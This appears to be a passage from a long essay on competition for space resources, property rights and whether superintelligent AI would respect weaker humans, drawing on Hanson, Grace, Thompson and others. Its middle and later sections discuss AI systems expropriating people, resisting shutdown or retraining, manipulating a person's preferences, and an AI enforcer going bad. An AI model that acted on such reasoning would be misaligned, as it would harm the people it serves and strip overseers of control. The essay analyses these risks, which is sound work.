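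The number of seeds is more worrying than their speed. Powers could keep sending more seeds to the same stars, add warships, or destroy what they can't hold. Writers disagree about how violent a settled galaxy would be. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres, calls his Hobbesian picture of it "largely flawed and unpersuasive". If defenders have the advantage, as Hanson assumed, conquest would be rare, but he allowed that powers might have enough resources to build long-range weapons capable of destroying a settled star. Such weapons would be quite useful for making threats, though not for acquiring resources.

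The number of stops also matters, because the selection Hanson describes needs many generations of colonies. In the 2008 chapter, he assumes that no seed can cross a million light-years reliably and quickly in one voyage. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued instead that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe straight to every galaxy still within reach. Each probe would copy itself on arrival and send the copies to the stars of its new galaxy. Their estimates of the time needed for all the launches range from six hours to about eleven thousand years.

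With only two hops, selection would have almost no generations to act on, so the colonists would probably hold the values of whoever launched first. That weakens the case that competition would turn colonists into pure expanders, but it makes launching first more valuable. More active probes might also outcompete direct ones. A probe that gathered matter and copied itself during the voyage could reach every part of a galaxy at about the same time, and might overtake the direct probe's slower second hop. However, it would have to accelerate the matter it collected to its own enormous speed, so it's far from clear that this approach would be worthwhile.

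### Colonists who value happy lives

The patient strategy that Assadi traces to Shulman is well suited to this race, because a civilization that wants to fill the stars with happy lives could expand almost as fast as one that only wants to spread. For its later plans, it mainly needs to carry extra instructions. These add almost no mass to a seed that can build an industry from raw rock, since such a seed already holds a vast library of designs and star maps. Slowing the seed by one part in a trillion would leave it about four light-days behind after 10 billion light-years, and random differences in route and luck would matter far more. The race will also end before such a small handicap can decide it, because the expansion of the universe is carrying all but the nearer galaxies out of reach.

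The 2008 chapter agrees that colonists can divert a tiny share of resources at stars far behind the frontier and stay competitive for a long time.

This is a good answer to the fear that expanders would inherit everything, but not to the fear of waste. If the race burns 40 percent of all resources and the two civilizations start out equal, happy lives get 30 percent of the original total. That's much better than nothing, but well short of the 50 percent that a peaceful division would have given them. If the control systems of its racing seeds can suffer, the civilization would also have to accept a lot of suffering on the way, because a million seeds fail for every one that lands.

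A more general version of the argument applies beyond space. Suppose an AI with bad values controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. *The strategy-stealing assumption* examines the hope that people would keep 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future because they could copy any strategy the AI used. This reasoning comes from games in which players divide a fixed total. In a race that uses up the resources at stake, the total is not fixed, and some strategies are then hard to copy.

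Threats are the clearest case. In this example, a careful power and its rival compete for the reachable universe. The careful power values the outcome at 3 if it gains control, 2 if its rival does, and 0 if war ruins the universe. The rival values its own control at 3 and either other outcome at 0. The careful power moves first, then the rival, and each may attack, wait or concede. An attack has a 60 percent chance of giving the attacker control and a 40 percent chance of ruining the universe. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of gaining control.

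If the rival gets a turn, it will attack, because a 60 percent chance is better than a 50 percent chance. Waiting is therefore worth 1.2 to the careful power, while attacking first is worth 1.8 and conceding is worth 2. So it concedes the universe without a fight. It does this because it would rather see the rival have the universe than see it ruined, and it could adopt the rival's position only if it stopped caring what happens to a universe it doesn't control.

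The example depends on those payoffs, and two powers that both dislike destruction would have strong reason to negotiate. Few people today want expansion for its own sake. But even a peaceful deal may favour whichever side minds destruction least.

### Enforcing borders near the speed of light

Hanson left property rights out because the seeds at the frontier travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and it's hard to see how anyone could stop them. If an illegal seed leaves at half the speed of light and has a ten-year start, a beam of light sent after it catches up in ten years. If the seed travels at 99 percent of the speed of light with the same start, the beam needs 990 years to reach it, by which time the seed is 990 light-years away, and a police ship would take even longer.

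The same physics protects an owner who has already left. If her seeds set off at 99 percent of the speed of light and a poacher follows ten years later at 99.9 percent, he doesn't overtake them for about 1,100 light-years. She already owns every star nearer than that when he arrives, and if defenders have the advantage, she can hold them without help.

This makes it risky for a star's owner to travel to it slowly. An owner who flew at a tenth of the speed of light to save fuel would need 10,000 years to reach a star that a poacher could reach in about 1,000. But she could send a small, fast seed to hold the star and leave the rest of the work until later. A small seed needs so little energy that securing the star this way could take only a tiny part of what the star is worth, provided that poachers don't respond with more seeds than she can repel.

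Colonists could also enforce some borders among themselves. The 2008 chapter describes "threads", groups of related colonies that block outsiders from the space behind them and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. Threads that cooperate better would gradually take over more of the frontier. Threads would still race each other there, so this cooperation would prevent only part of the waste.

Deposits held at home would deter a power that planned to stay there, but not colonists who planned to leave with everything they owned. So the most reliable place to stop an illegal seed is the launch site. Before anyone departs, every possible launcher is within a few light-hours, close enough to inspect and, if necessary, attack.

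Hanson thinks the crucial era begins when competitive colonization first becomes possible. As long as the economy near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced ships to overrun anyone who broke the rules. It loses this ability once growth slows. If enough colonists with different aims are already moving away fast enough by then, no threat or reward from home will coordinate them again. His result about late departures is mildly encouraging, because the best time to leave and the end of effective policing both come when growth slows.

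An unbreakable inspection regime that covered every launcher and decided who could settle where would be a singleton, even if it didn't regulate what owners did with their stars. But if small guard seeds take few resources to make and defence is strong, several independent powers might keep to their borders without such a regime. So the open-access reply is right about what causes the race, but nobody knows yet whether a world without a singleton can remove that cause, because the answer depends on weapons and detection.

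### Dividing space before anyone leaves

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, so no government could grant title to a star today. The rules on using resources in space are looser. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* notes that American law and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, allow companies to mine asteroids, and that nothing forbids using the material to surround the sun with solar collectors.

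The essay describes a contest for the galaxy as a failure in itself, because of the conflict and waste it would bring. According to the essay, an earlier contest, either for control of Earth or for the sun's energy, would probably matter more. In one plan for building a swarm of collectors around the sun, 99 percent of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year mining operation, because the first collectors power the machines that make the next ones. The essay estimates that a rival who noticed such a project after four years would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, $40 billion instead of $500 million. The winner of the contest for the sun's energy could launch seeds while everyone else was still negotiating, and would not have to divide the stars with anyone.

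The essay presents its construction times as a personal guess, and most of the machinery doesn't exist. It gives only about a 20 percent chance that anyone could hide such a project even for a while. But its practical advice doesn't depend much on the dates. It recommends cautious and inclusive rules for asteroid mining, space-based solar power and manufacturing in orbit, because the rules for larger projects will probably grow out of these.

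It's less obvious when to decide who gets what. Forethought's point about early bargains applies especially to galaxies, which seem like more than anyone could want until people have had time to want more. The philosopher Toby Ord has recommended the opposite order, with a "long reflection" on what is valuable before humanity spreads to the stars. Waiting would put very little of the universe out of reach. But everyone would have to wait, since one seed launched in the first decade of a thousand-year reflection could be nearly 1,000 light-years away by its end.

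The parties could instead divide the stars first and reflect afterwards. Each could send small seeds to its own region with instructions to hold the stars there, leave them mostly unused, and wait for further orders. The seeds would have to obey the parties that sent them many centuries after those parties had lost any power to punish them.

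## Whether stronger AI systems would respect weaker parties' property

A party that sends seeds to hold distant stars has to trust them long after it loses the ability to punish them. People could face the same problem on Earth if AI systems became far stronger than humans. In a market order, people remain principals only as long as they own something, and if that happened, they would own it only because stronger parties let them.

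### One law for everyone

Hanson thought people should worry more about which laws AI systems obey than about what the systems want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, he compared choosing what robots to build with choosing a foreign country to live in. People would want neighbours who valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and didn't rob them. Few would look for a country whose citizens were weak and stupid, or check how those citizens answered surveys about their values. A retiree would care less about having valued skills but just as much about not being robbed. Hanson expected people to become like retirees once robots were vastly more capable, so he wanted robots to keep the peace with people by the same law they used among themselves.

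His post the next day, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, explains why the robots might obey that law. A majority could rob today's retirees, but organizing the robbery would take effort, and its success would make the next one easier to organize, giving everyone more reason to fear being next. Intended victims with many friends and customers would also hear of the plan early and could suggest robbing somebody else. Hanson therefore wanted robots to live and trade among people, and thought it unwise to treat them as a separate class.

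The researcher Katja Grace developed the argument further in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever one party tries to dominate another. A plotter has to win over most of the group, weighted by power, before anyone reports the plot. If many AI systems are strong and no small group of them dominates the rest, it doesn't matter much that people are weak. But she doubts that today's peace proves much, because most people wouldn't rob pensioners even if they could get away with it, and AI systems may not have the same sympathy.

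The fear of setting a precedent deters AI systems less when there is more to take. If seizing everything people own would make each AI 1 percent richer, a risk-neutral AI would refuse once it thought the precedent added more than about a 1 percent chance of losing everything itself. But if people still owned 90 percent of the world's wealth, seizing it would make the AI systems ten times as rich, and they would accept an added risk of up to 90 percent. This protection is therefore weakest early on, when people own nearly everything, although AI systems may not yet be strong enough to take it.

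Another advantage of law, which Grace describes in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, is that outsiders can check whether a system follows a simple rule more easily than whether it has good values. With some effort, inspectors can find out whether a company gives its staff toilet breaks, but they could hardly work out whether its break policy is the best one by everybody's values. She concedes that values probably matter most if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, since nobody could then make it follow a rule.

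### A law that covers only AI systems

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that two AI systems could agree to leave each other's property alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people, just as people who respect each other's property don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AI systems might also be able to inspect each other's minds or jointly build an AI they both trust, as in the mergers described earlier. People couldn't take part because they couldn't tell a fair design from a fraudulent one.

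In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi answers that AI systems can at least talk to people, whereas farmers can't negotiate with hens. Amazon is much better at organizing than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take about $1 trillion in property from Alaskans. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. He also doubts that AI systems will understand each other well enough to avoid this loss of trust, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

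Amazon and the ice cream seller are subject to the same legal system, enforced by a government stronger than either. Conquest is a closer comparison, and a less reassuring one. In the 1830s the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and drove them from their land, even though many had taken up settled farming. Assadi argues that this was costly because other tribes then had less reason to believe American promises. But the settlers drew a clear line between the Cherokees' property and their own. Their titles to their own farms remained secure, and the American economy kept growing.

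Grace had warned that if a boundary like this is obvious enough, strong parties can treat robbing everyone on the other side as a special case, and nobody on their own side needs to fear being next. She thought people would be safer with a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, and in much more danger if AI systems had a separate legal system from the start. Assadi similarly thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful society of AI systems appears suddenly than if various AI systems gradually join organizations that include people.

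### Why being useful isn't enough

People might hope to be useful enough to stronger AI that it won't rob them. Comparative advantage gives them some reason for this hope, because even a party that is worse at everything can have something worth buying. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either design 100 machines or mine 10 tonnes of zinc, while a person can either design one machine or mine one tonne. The AI gives up 10 designs for each tonne it mines, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the AI gives her five designs for each tonne of her zinc, even though it can mine ten times as fast as she can.

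This shows that an AI does better by trading with a person than by leaving her alone, but not that trade is better for it than theft. Suppose the person produces 1 unit of output a day, and the AI could produce 10 with the land and energy that sustain her. If it trades with her, it gains at most 1 unit a day, even if it pays her almost nothing. If it takes the land and energy, it gains 10. It will therefore prefer theft unless it would lose more than 9 units a day to the effort of stealing and any punishment. Grace states in general terms that the strong gain by stealing when the value of the property, minus what they lose by taking it, is greater than the value of anything its owner might produce with it.

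Parties other than the victim can punish the theft. If the AI earns 1,000 a day by dealing with other AI systems, a 1 percent chance that they would permanently shun it has an expected cost of 10 a day, which is enough to deter the theft. The person's safety then depends much more on how the other AI systems would react than on her work.

She might also earn far more by renting out land than by working. If an AI could grow her food on a tenth of her land, she could rent out the rest for up to 9 units a day. But the higher the rent, the more the AI would save by stealing the land instead.

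### Thompson's three models

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare would get zinc from the people who own it. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than they would from the theft itself, the AI pays for the zinc. Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish and looks for other reasons it might hold back.

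In the first model, several equally strong AI systems each control a territory. People can move part of their production to a rival that takes less, and they leave for good if the local AI ever takes everything. The AI would get S in the period when it took everything and only s in each later one. It could instead skim, which means taking a smaller amount T every period and leaving people enough that they stay. If a unit next period is worth δ units to the AI now, it skims when

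δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI skims if δ is at least one half. A patient AI limits what it takes because it would lose more later than it could gain now by taking more.

In the second model, one AI dominates and people cannot escape it. The same inequality applies, but s is now low because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. A patient AI therefore taxes them moderately and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on his subjects' output has an interest in their prosperity.

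In the third model, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no later income to protect. People first decide how much zinc to produce. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, the AI can go elsewhere or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. If trade is worth 5 to the AI and going elsewhere is worth 4, it pays in advance as long as it values a delayed unit at least 80 percent as much as an immediate one. If it is less patient, it ignores people and they live at subsistence. Thompson based this model on the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

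According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape, and the AI is impatient. But in the first two models, the AI never pays for anything. People survive because they are worth taxing, and Thompson accepts that a dominant AI might be a "rational slave-owner". This outcome is better than extinction, but it isn't a market order in which people are principals.

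More seriously, none of the models lets the AI replace the people. It can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, but it could steal the mine and run it with machines. A more patient AI could then find theft more attractive. In the earlier example, taking the person's land and energy gains the AI 9 more each day than the best possible trade. Suppose the seizure has a one-time cost of 500. If the AI discounts each day's income by 10 percent relative to the day before, the extra income is worth 90 in total, so the AI leaves her alone. If it discounts by only 1 percent, the extra income is worth 900, so the AI takes her land and energy.

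Thompson suggests that the AI would still want people to produce zinc because it has better uses for its own processing power. That is a good reason for a superintelligence not to do the mining itself. But it could give the job to a simple machine, which might need much less land and energy than a person.

### When the strong buy nothing from the weak

Thompson's AI systems hold back because they want what people make. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy in which stronger agents don't want what people make. No agent steals in this model. Each agent spends a fixed fraction of its money on each seller, possibly including itself, and tries to do as well as possible in the long run. Spending on others helps an agent only if enough of the money comes back to it.

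This has an odd result when there are two agents and the other one spends all its money on your products. You eventually hold all the money if you buy only from yourself, but half of it on average if you buy only from the other agent. Buying from the other agent is therefore worthwhile only if each dollar gets you at least twice as much there as at home.

The model then has two strong agents and two weak ones, and any buyer gets more per dollar from a strong seller than from a weak one. A strong agent never buys from a weak one, because it gets more for its money by buying from itself and also keeps the money. A weak agent doesn't buy from the strong either, because it would never get its money back. The two groups end up with separate economies, and the strong agents bring the weak ones no economic benefit.

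This result depends heavily on the assumption that what a dollar buys has a fixed value. Normally a weak seller can cut prices until buyers are interested, which is how comparative advantage works in practice. People could also rent their land to AI systems, and the rent would bring the money back. The model is more worrying for people who have only their labour to offer. It is also a problem for Thompson's argument, because AI systems that want nothing people make have no reason to preserve people's output. People's safety would then depend on law, or on AI systems caring about them.

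### Legal rights for AI systems

Some writers think people could make their own property safer by letting AI systems own property too. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from present law, under which an AI system is a company's property. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company would prefer a system with 80 percent overlap, so it has reason to shut the current one down or retrain it. The system has reason to resist, and its resistance gives governments reason to join in. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means trying to destroy or disempower the other side.

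Threats of legal punishment wouldn't deter the AI much, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would work. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and any benefit to the AI systems would come at people's expense. They propose rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have.

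These rights wouldn't make a peace treaty enforceable, since a breach might leave nobody able to sue. But they would allow billions of ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. Suppose striking first is worth 5 more to each side than peace without trade, and trade would bring each side 1 a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the trade is worth 10 today, so each side prefers peace if it expects the other to keep it. If trade with people brought an AI only 0.1 a year, it would be worth 1 today, and the AI would strike. Salib and Goldstein expect people's work to remain worth buying for longer than many others do, but peace also depends on how much that work is worth.

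Assadi supports similar rights because an AI with savings would have something to lose if property rights collapsed. This reason would still apply if human work were worthless. He adds that a company could recover its training costs only if its AI systems chose to give it part of their wages, so it would have more reason to make them share its goals. But an AI that shares its developer's goals isn't necessarily safe for anyone else.

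Both proposals also turn AI systems into principals. That may reduce their reasons to rebel, but it lets them accumulate property lawfully, and they might eventually own nearly everything that way.

### Losing control without theft

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence step by step as AI systems take over their roles in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI rebels. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that need disappears, citizens may keep their formal rights but find them harder to enforce.

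Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The human residents must obey these decisions and use the property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power. The humans wouldn't have to break the law to get it, since they would write the options and decide what counted as a benefit. People who relied on AI systems to explain their investments, draft their laws and judge their disputes could be in a similar position, and might approve every decision without understanding it.

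Equal treatment wouldn't necessarily protect weaker parties. Suppose a government taxes every plot like the one in the earlier example at 2 a day. An AI that earns 10 from its plot can easily pay, but a person who earns 1 from hers has to rent it out or sell it. Hanson's argument from precedent gives AI systems little reason to oppose such a tax, because it applies to everyone and they can afford it. A person who rents most of her land to an AI could pay the tax and still live well, as long as the rent keeps coming and the tax doesn't rise. A tenant has no land to rent out, and AI systems could outbid her for her home, as under Malthusian competition.

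## Markets under a single enforcer

If AI systems outbid a tenant for her home, she has no remedy when everyone strong enough to change the rules gains from them. A single enforcer with power over all the owners could change those rules. Bostrom imagined one such enforcer, a security machine that would be hardly noticeable. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a human version, the night-watchman state, which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

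A night watchman keeps trade peaceful, however unequal the traders are. To ensure the poorer ones also live well, it would have to redistribute property. A theorem in economics suggests it might have to do little else.

### Redistributing first and trading afterwards

According to the second welfare theorem, under certain conditions, trade at market prices can produce any Pareto-efficient outcome if someone first redistributes what the parties own. A government that objects to the distribution of wealth can therefore redistribute property without controlling prices.

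Suppose a woman and an AI system share 100 units of land and 100 units of compute, and both take market prices as given. She spends three quarters of her wealth on land and the rest on compute, and the AI does the reverse. If the AI starts with 90 units of each and she has 10, trade leaves her with 25 units of land and 3.6 of compute. This is efficient but very unequal. If an enforcer moves 40 units of each from the AI to her before they trade, land and compute exchange one for one. She then swaps 25 units of compute for 25 of land, which leaves her with 75 units of land and 25 of compute.

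The enforcer aimed only to give both parties an equal start, so it didn't have to set a price or know what either party wanted. But it had to be strong enough to take nearly half of what the stronger party owned.

The classical proof requires, roughly, that owners like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes and that production has no economies of scale. AI development can violate the second requirement, since a developer with twice as much compute can get more than twice the output. Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) lists seven conditions that the proof needs when some parties are AI systems too capable for the institutions that govern them.

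The theorem assumes a fixed list of parties, but AIs can change that list by copying themselves, merging or splitting. If the enforcer in the example gives every party an equal share, the AI can make nine copies of itself before the division and leave the woman with an eleventh of everything. The enforcer therefore needs rules for which minds count as separate parties and whether an AI's welfare counts at all.

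Another condition is that nobody changes a party's preferences between the redistribution and the trade. Suppose that after the transfer, the AI persuades the woman that she has little use for compute, and she now wants to spend only 5 percent of her wealth on it. She ends up with about 79 units of land and 6 of compute. The AI gets 94 units of compute instead of 75, and gives up only about 4 more units of land in return. The woman is content with this outcome, though by her old preferences she has lost a great deal. Economists usually judge harm by the victim's preferences, but that test doesn't work when someone has changed those preferences.

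Perrier adds that some rights need direct protection because no payment can replace them. The enforcer must also govern how AI systems modify themselves, decide which preferences count if a system's choices vary with context, and distinguish the intended outcome from an imitation.

Perrier shows that the standard proof needs these conditions, not that a market would work badly without them. An equal start might be much better for the woman than an unequal one, even if some manipulation follows. But meeting the conditions would take a larger enforcer than Nozick's, because it would have to register copies, police persuasion and inspect AI systems.

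### Preventing arms races

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the leading powers, perhaps the United States and China, build a superintelligence whose only job is to keep the peace. It would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary crimes to national governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack couldn't succeed. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people.

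The enforcer would also have to block or audit any training run that might produce a rival superintelligence. Its duties are few, but they require it to stay stronger than every army and every other AI system. Under the essay's proposal, it would keep improving itself so that it could safely let other systems become more capable too.

A treaty might achieve much of this without concentrating power as much. The essay suggests that each country could let the others verify how it trains its AI, or that an American system and a Chinese one could oversee each other's side of the world. Either arrangement could prevent an arms race if the others detected cheating early enough to respond. The essay leaves open what would happen if the two overseers disagreed, for example about an invasion of Taiwan.

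### Limiting copying

Protecting wages or leisure from Malthusian competition takes less force than stopping an army but much more inspection, because a copy needs only a computer to run on. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could reshape the population's fitness function, that is, change which traits help a lineage multiply. It could use taxes and subsidies instead of a ban, though it would still have to know who was running which minds.

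A treaty could more easily stop copies from taking political power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends that countries in an AI coalition have fixed voting weights, since under one person, one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could seize control. Suppose two countries start with equal populations, and one doubles its population every month by adding digital citizens. After a year it would have 99.98 percent of the people. Fixed weights would hold it to half the votes without anyone having to count copies, though they would not keep wages up. Forethought acknowledges that the weights can also become very disproportionate. In this example, each citizen of the slower-growing country would have 4,096 times the voting power of a citizen of the faster-growing one.

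### Assigning unowned resources

Courts and land registries can protect property titles on Earth, but news of a distant conquest may take millions of years to reach the nearest galaxy that could respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending the enforcer along with the settlers. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligence that keeps a decisive strategic advantage over the new colony and lets no further probe leave without a copy of itself.

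These nightwatchmen would enforce property rights and any rules against wasteful racing. They would also stop a star's inhabitants from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or destroying everything within reach, which could happen even if defence was so strong that nobody could conquer anyone. Such destruction might be possible by triggering vacuum decay, a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, but physicists don't know whether anyone could trigger it.

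This task requires the most power of the three, since the enforcer has to be supreme in every settled system and may have to monitor every large industrial site. A treaty could divide the stars before anyone set out to settle them, and strong defences might then protect most borders without an enforcer. But a treaty between distant colonies could hardly stop one of them from torturing its own inhabitants.

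The enforcer also has to decide which claims to recognize. In the night-watchman essay's example, England in 1700 gives the other major powers all its claims to Canada in exchange for everything in the Milky Way except Earth. Few people today would accept that treaty, because its signatories didn't speak for later generations or understand what they were giving up. The essay's watchman would therefore stop a country from settling space it had acquired too early. This rule is sensible, but it goes well beyond keeping the peace, because the enforcer would be cancelling a contract that both sides had willingly signed.

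### Federations

In a federation, members keep their own governments but give certain powers to a common centre, which can act through its own officials and forces. Under the first US constitution, Congress could ask the states for money but couldn't tax, and the states often didn't pay. The second constitution let Congress tax people directly and raise an army. When eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the federal government defeated them in a war. By Bostrom's definition, a world federation becomes a singleton once no member or group of members could win such a war.

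A federation would need as much force as a machine enforcer to perform the same tasks. Its advantage is that several governments control the force, so if one of them became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought gives this as a reason to prefer a multilateral AI project to a national one. It thinks the first project to build human-level AI could become a world government if AI then improved fast enough. It favours an interim agreement that members would have to renegotiate after some years, as the founders of the satellite consortium Intelsat did.

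Forethought would also limit formal power to a coalition of democracies. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. It adds that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Counting this way makes it easy to overlook that the last step covers most of humanity. Excluded countries with nuclear weapons might strike first, so Forethought recommends offering them large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. It is hard to see what would make those assurances credible once the coalition was strong enough to ignore them.

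### Moral trade

An enforcer that upheld contracts could help people trade on differences in their values as well as in their property. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its example, Victoria cares most about animals, and Paul cares about poverty but not about animals. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and both think the world is better for it.

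Even people with opposing goals can trade. For example, if Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, their donations would largely cancel out. They could instead agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. A website called Repledge planned to pair Democratic and Republican donors in this way before the 2012 US election, but it closed before making any trades, probably because of legal doubts.

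Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat. Deposits in escrow or legal penalties could help with this, but distance makes checking harder. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, creates blissful minds for Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, while Andy runs copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps creating those minds for about two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and make him keep his promise.

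Victoria also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Contract law can't establish that, and it helps even less against someone who starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. This is close to extortion, which the enforcer in the night-watchman essay is meant to prevent. In the essay's example, the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. To tell a threat from an offer, the enforcer has to judge what each side would have done if there had been nothing to bargain over, which takes far more discretion than detecting an invasion.

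Moral trade needs more than one party with something to offer. *How to make the future better* argues that a dictator probably won't have the best moral views and would have nobody else to trade with. A commenter replies that a decentralized, competitive world might derail philosophical progress and so lose even larger opportunities. A single enforcer could in principle avoid both problems by limiting competition without taking over what people own. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests a possible bargain between people who want the future to remain recognizably human and people who would welcome very different successors.

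Some recent proposals would protect this variety through early agreements between the major powers. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future without such agreements, in which one power eventually pulls ahead and the losers get nothing because it is too late to negotiate. It contrasts this with a future in which power-sharing deals, enforced partly by AI systems, lead to a more pluralistic outcome. But *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warns that people could commit themselves to terms with huge consequences before they are wise enough, and recommends serious guardrails.

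An enforcer that cancelled premature claims to space might also cancel some of these deals. The conflict is smaller if the early deals guarantee each party a minimum share but don't yet specify which resources it gets. For example, a treaty from 1700 that promised every country some part of space would seem much fairer today than the sale of the Milky Way.

### If the enforcer goes bad

Bostrom's list of a singleton's disadvantages begins with the risk of creating a bad one. If a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, and there is no outside society to limit the damage. When a state goes bad, rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign technology may gradually reach it. More successful societies also give its reformers and revolutionaries a model. East Germany lost so many people to the West that it built a wall in 1961 to keep them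 in, and even then its citizens could see how people lived on the other side.

These corrections are slow and sometimes fail. North Korea, for example, has survived for decades next to a much richer neighbour. But even weak corrections make a large difference over long periods. Suppose a government has a 1 percent chance of going bad each century, and a bad government in a world of many states has a 50 percent chance of recovering each century. In the long run, about 2 percent of the states will be bad at any time. If a singleton has the same chance of going bad but can never recover, it has a 63 percent chance of going bad within 10,000 years. To bring that down to 2 percent, its risk would have to be about one in 5,000 per century.

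Bostrom also says that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy whose inefficiency might outweigh the gains from coordination. He adds that creating a singleton could be dangerous, especially if one group tried to do it by force, but that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

He responds to the concern about losing outside correction by suggesting that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within it. People could then leave a badly run province, and better-run neighbouring provinces could serve as examples for it. He also suggests that a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal diversity if that served its goals.

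This diversity would help to correct the provinces but not the enforcer. No province could overtake or invade the enforcer, and emigrants would still live under it. The diversity would also last only as long as the enforcer allowed it, and an enforcer that had gone bad might end it. The arrangement in Bostrom's reply would therefore reduce the damage a good singleton might do through bad local policies, but it would offer little protection against a bad singleton.

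Proposals for AI enforcers try to solve this by setting the enforcer's goals before it has any power. Forethought hopes that engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure systems with precisely specified duties. It concedes that nobody should trust a present-day government with such surveillance, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents.

A proof might still contain a mistake, and if every nightwatchman had the same design, they would all have the same flaw. Different designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of twenty independent designs is flawed. That added risk is worth taking if a flawed nightwatchman can ruin only its own region, but it is far too great if a single rogue star could destroy everything within reach.

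The rules could also be wrong. Early mistakes would last forever if nobody could change the rules, but if changing them were easy, whoever took control of the amendment process would also control the strongest force in existence. The night-watchman essay proposes requiring a consensus of the major powers to amend the enforcer's duties or retire it. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the settled galaxies out of each other's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to others, though nobody could stop a galaxy's inhabitants from making each other suffer. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would keep to their narrow duties.
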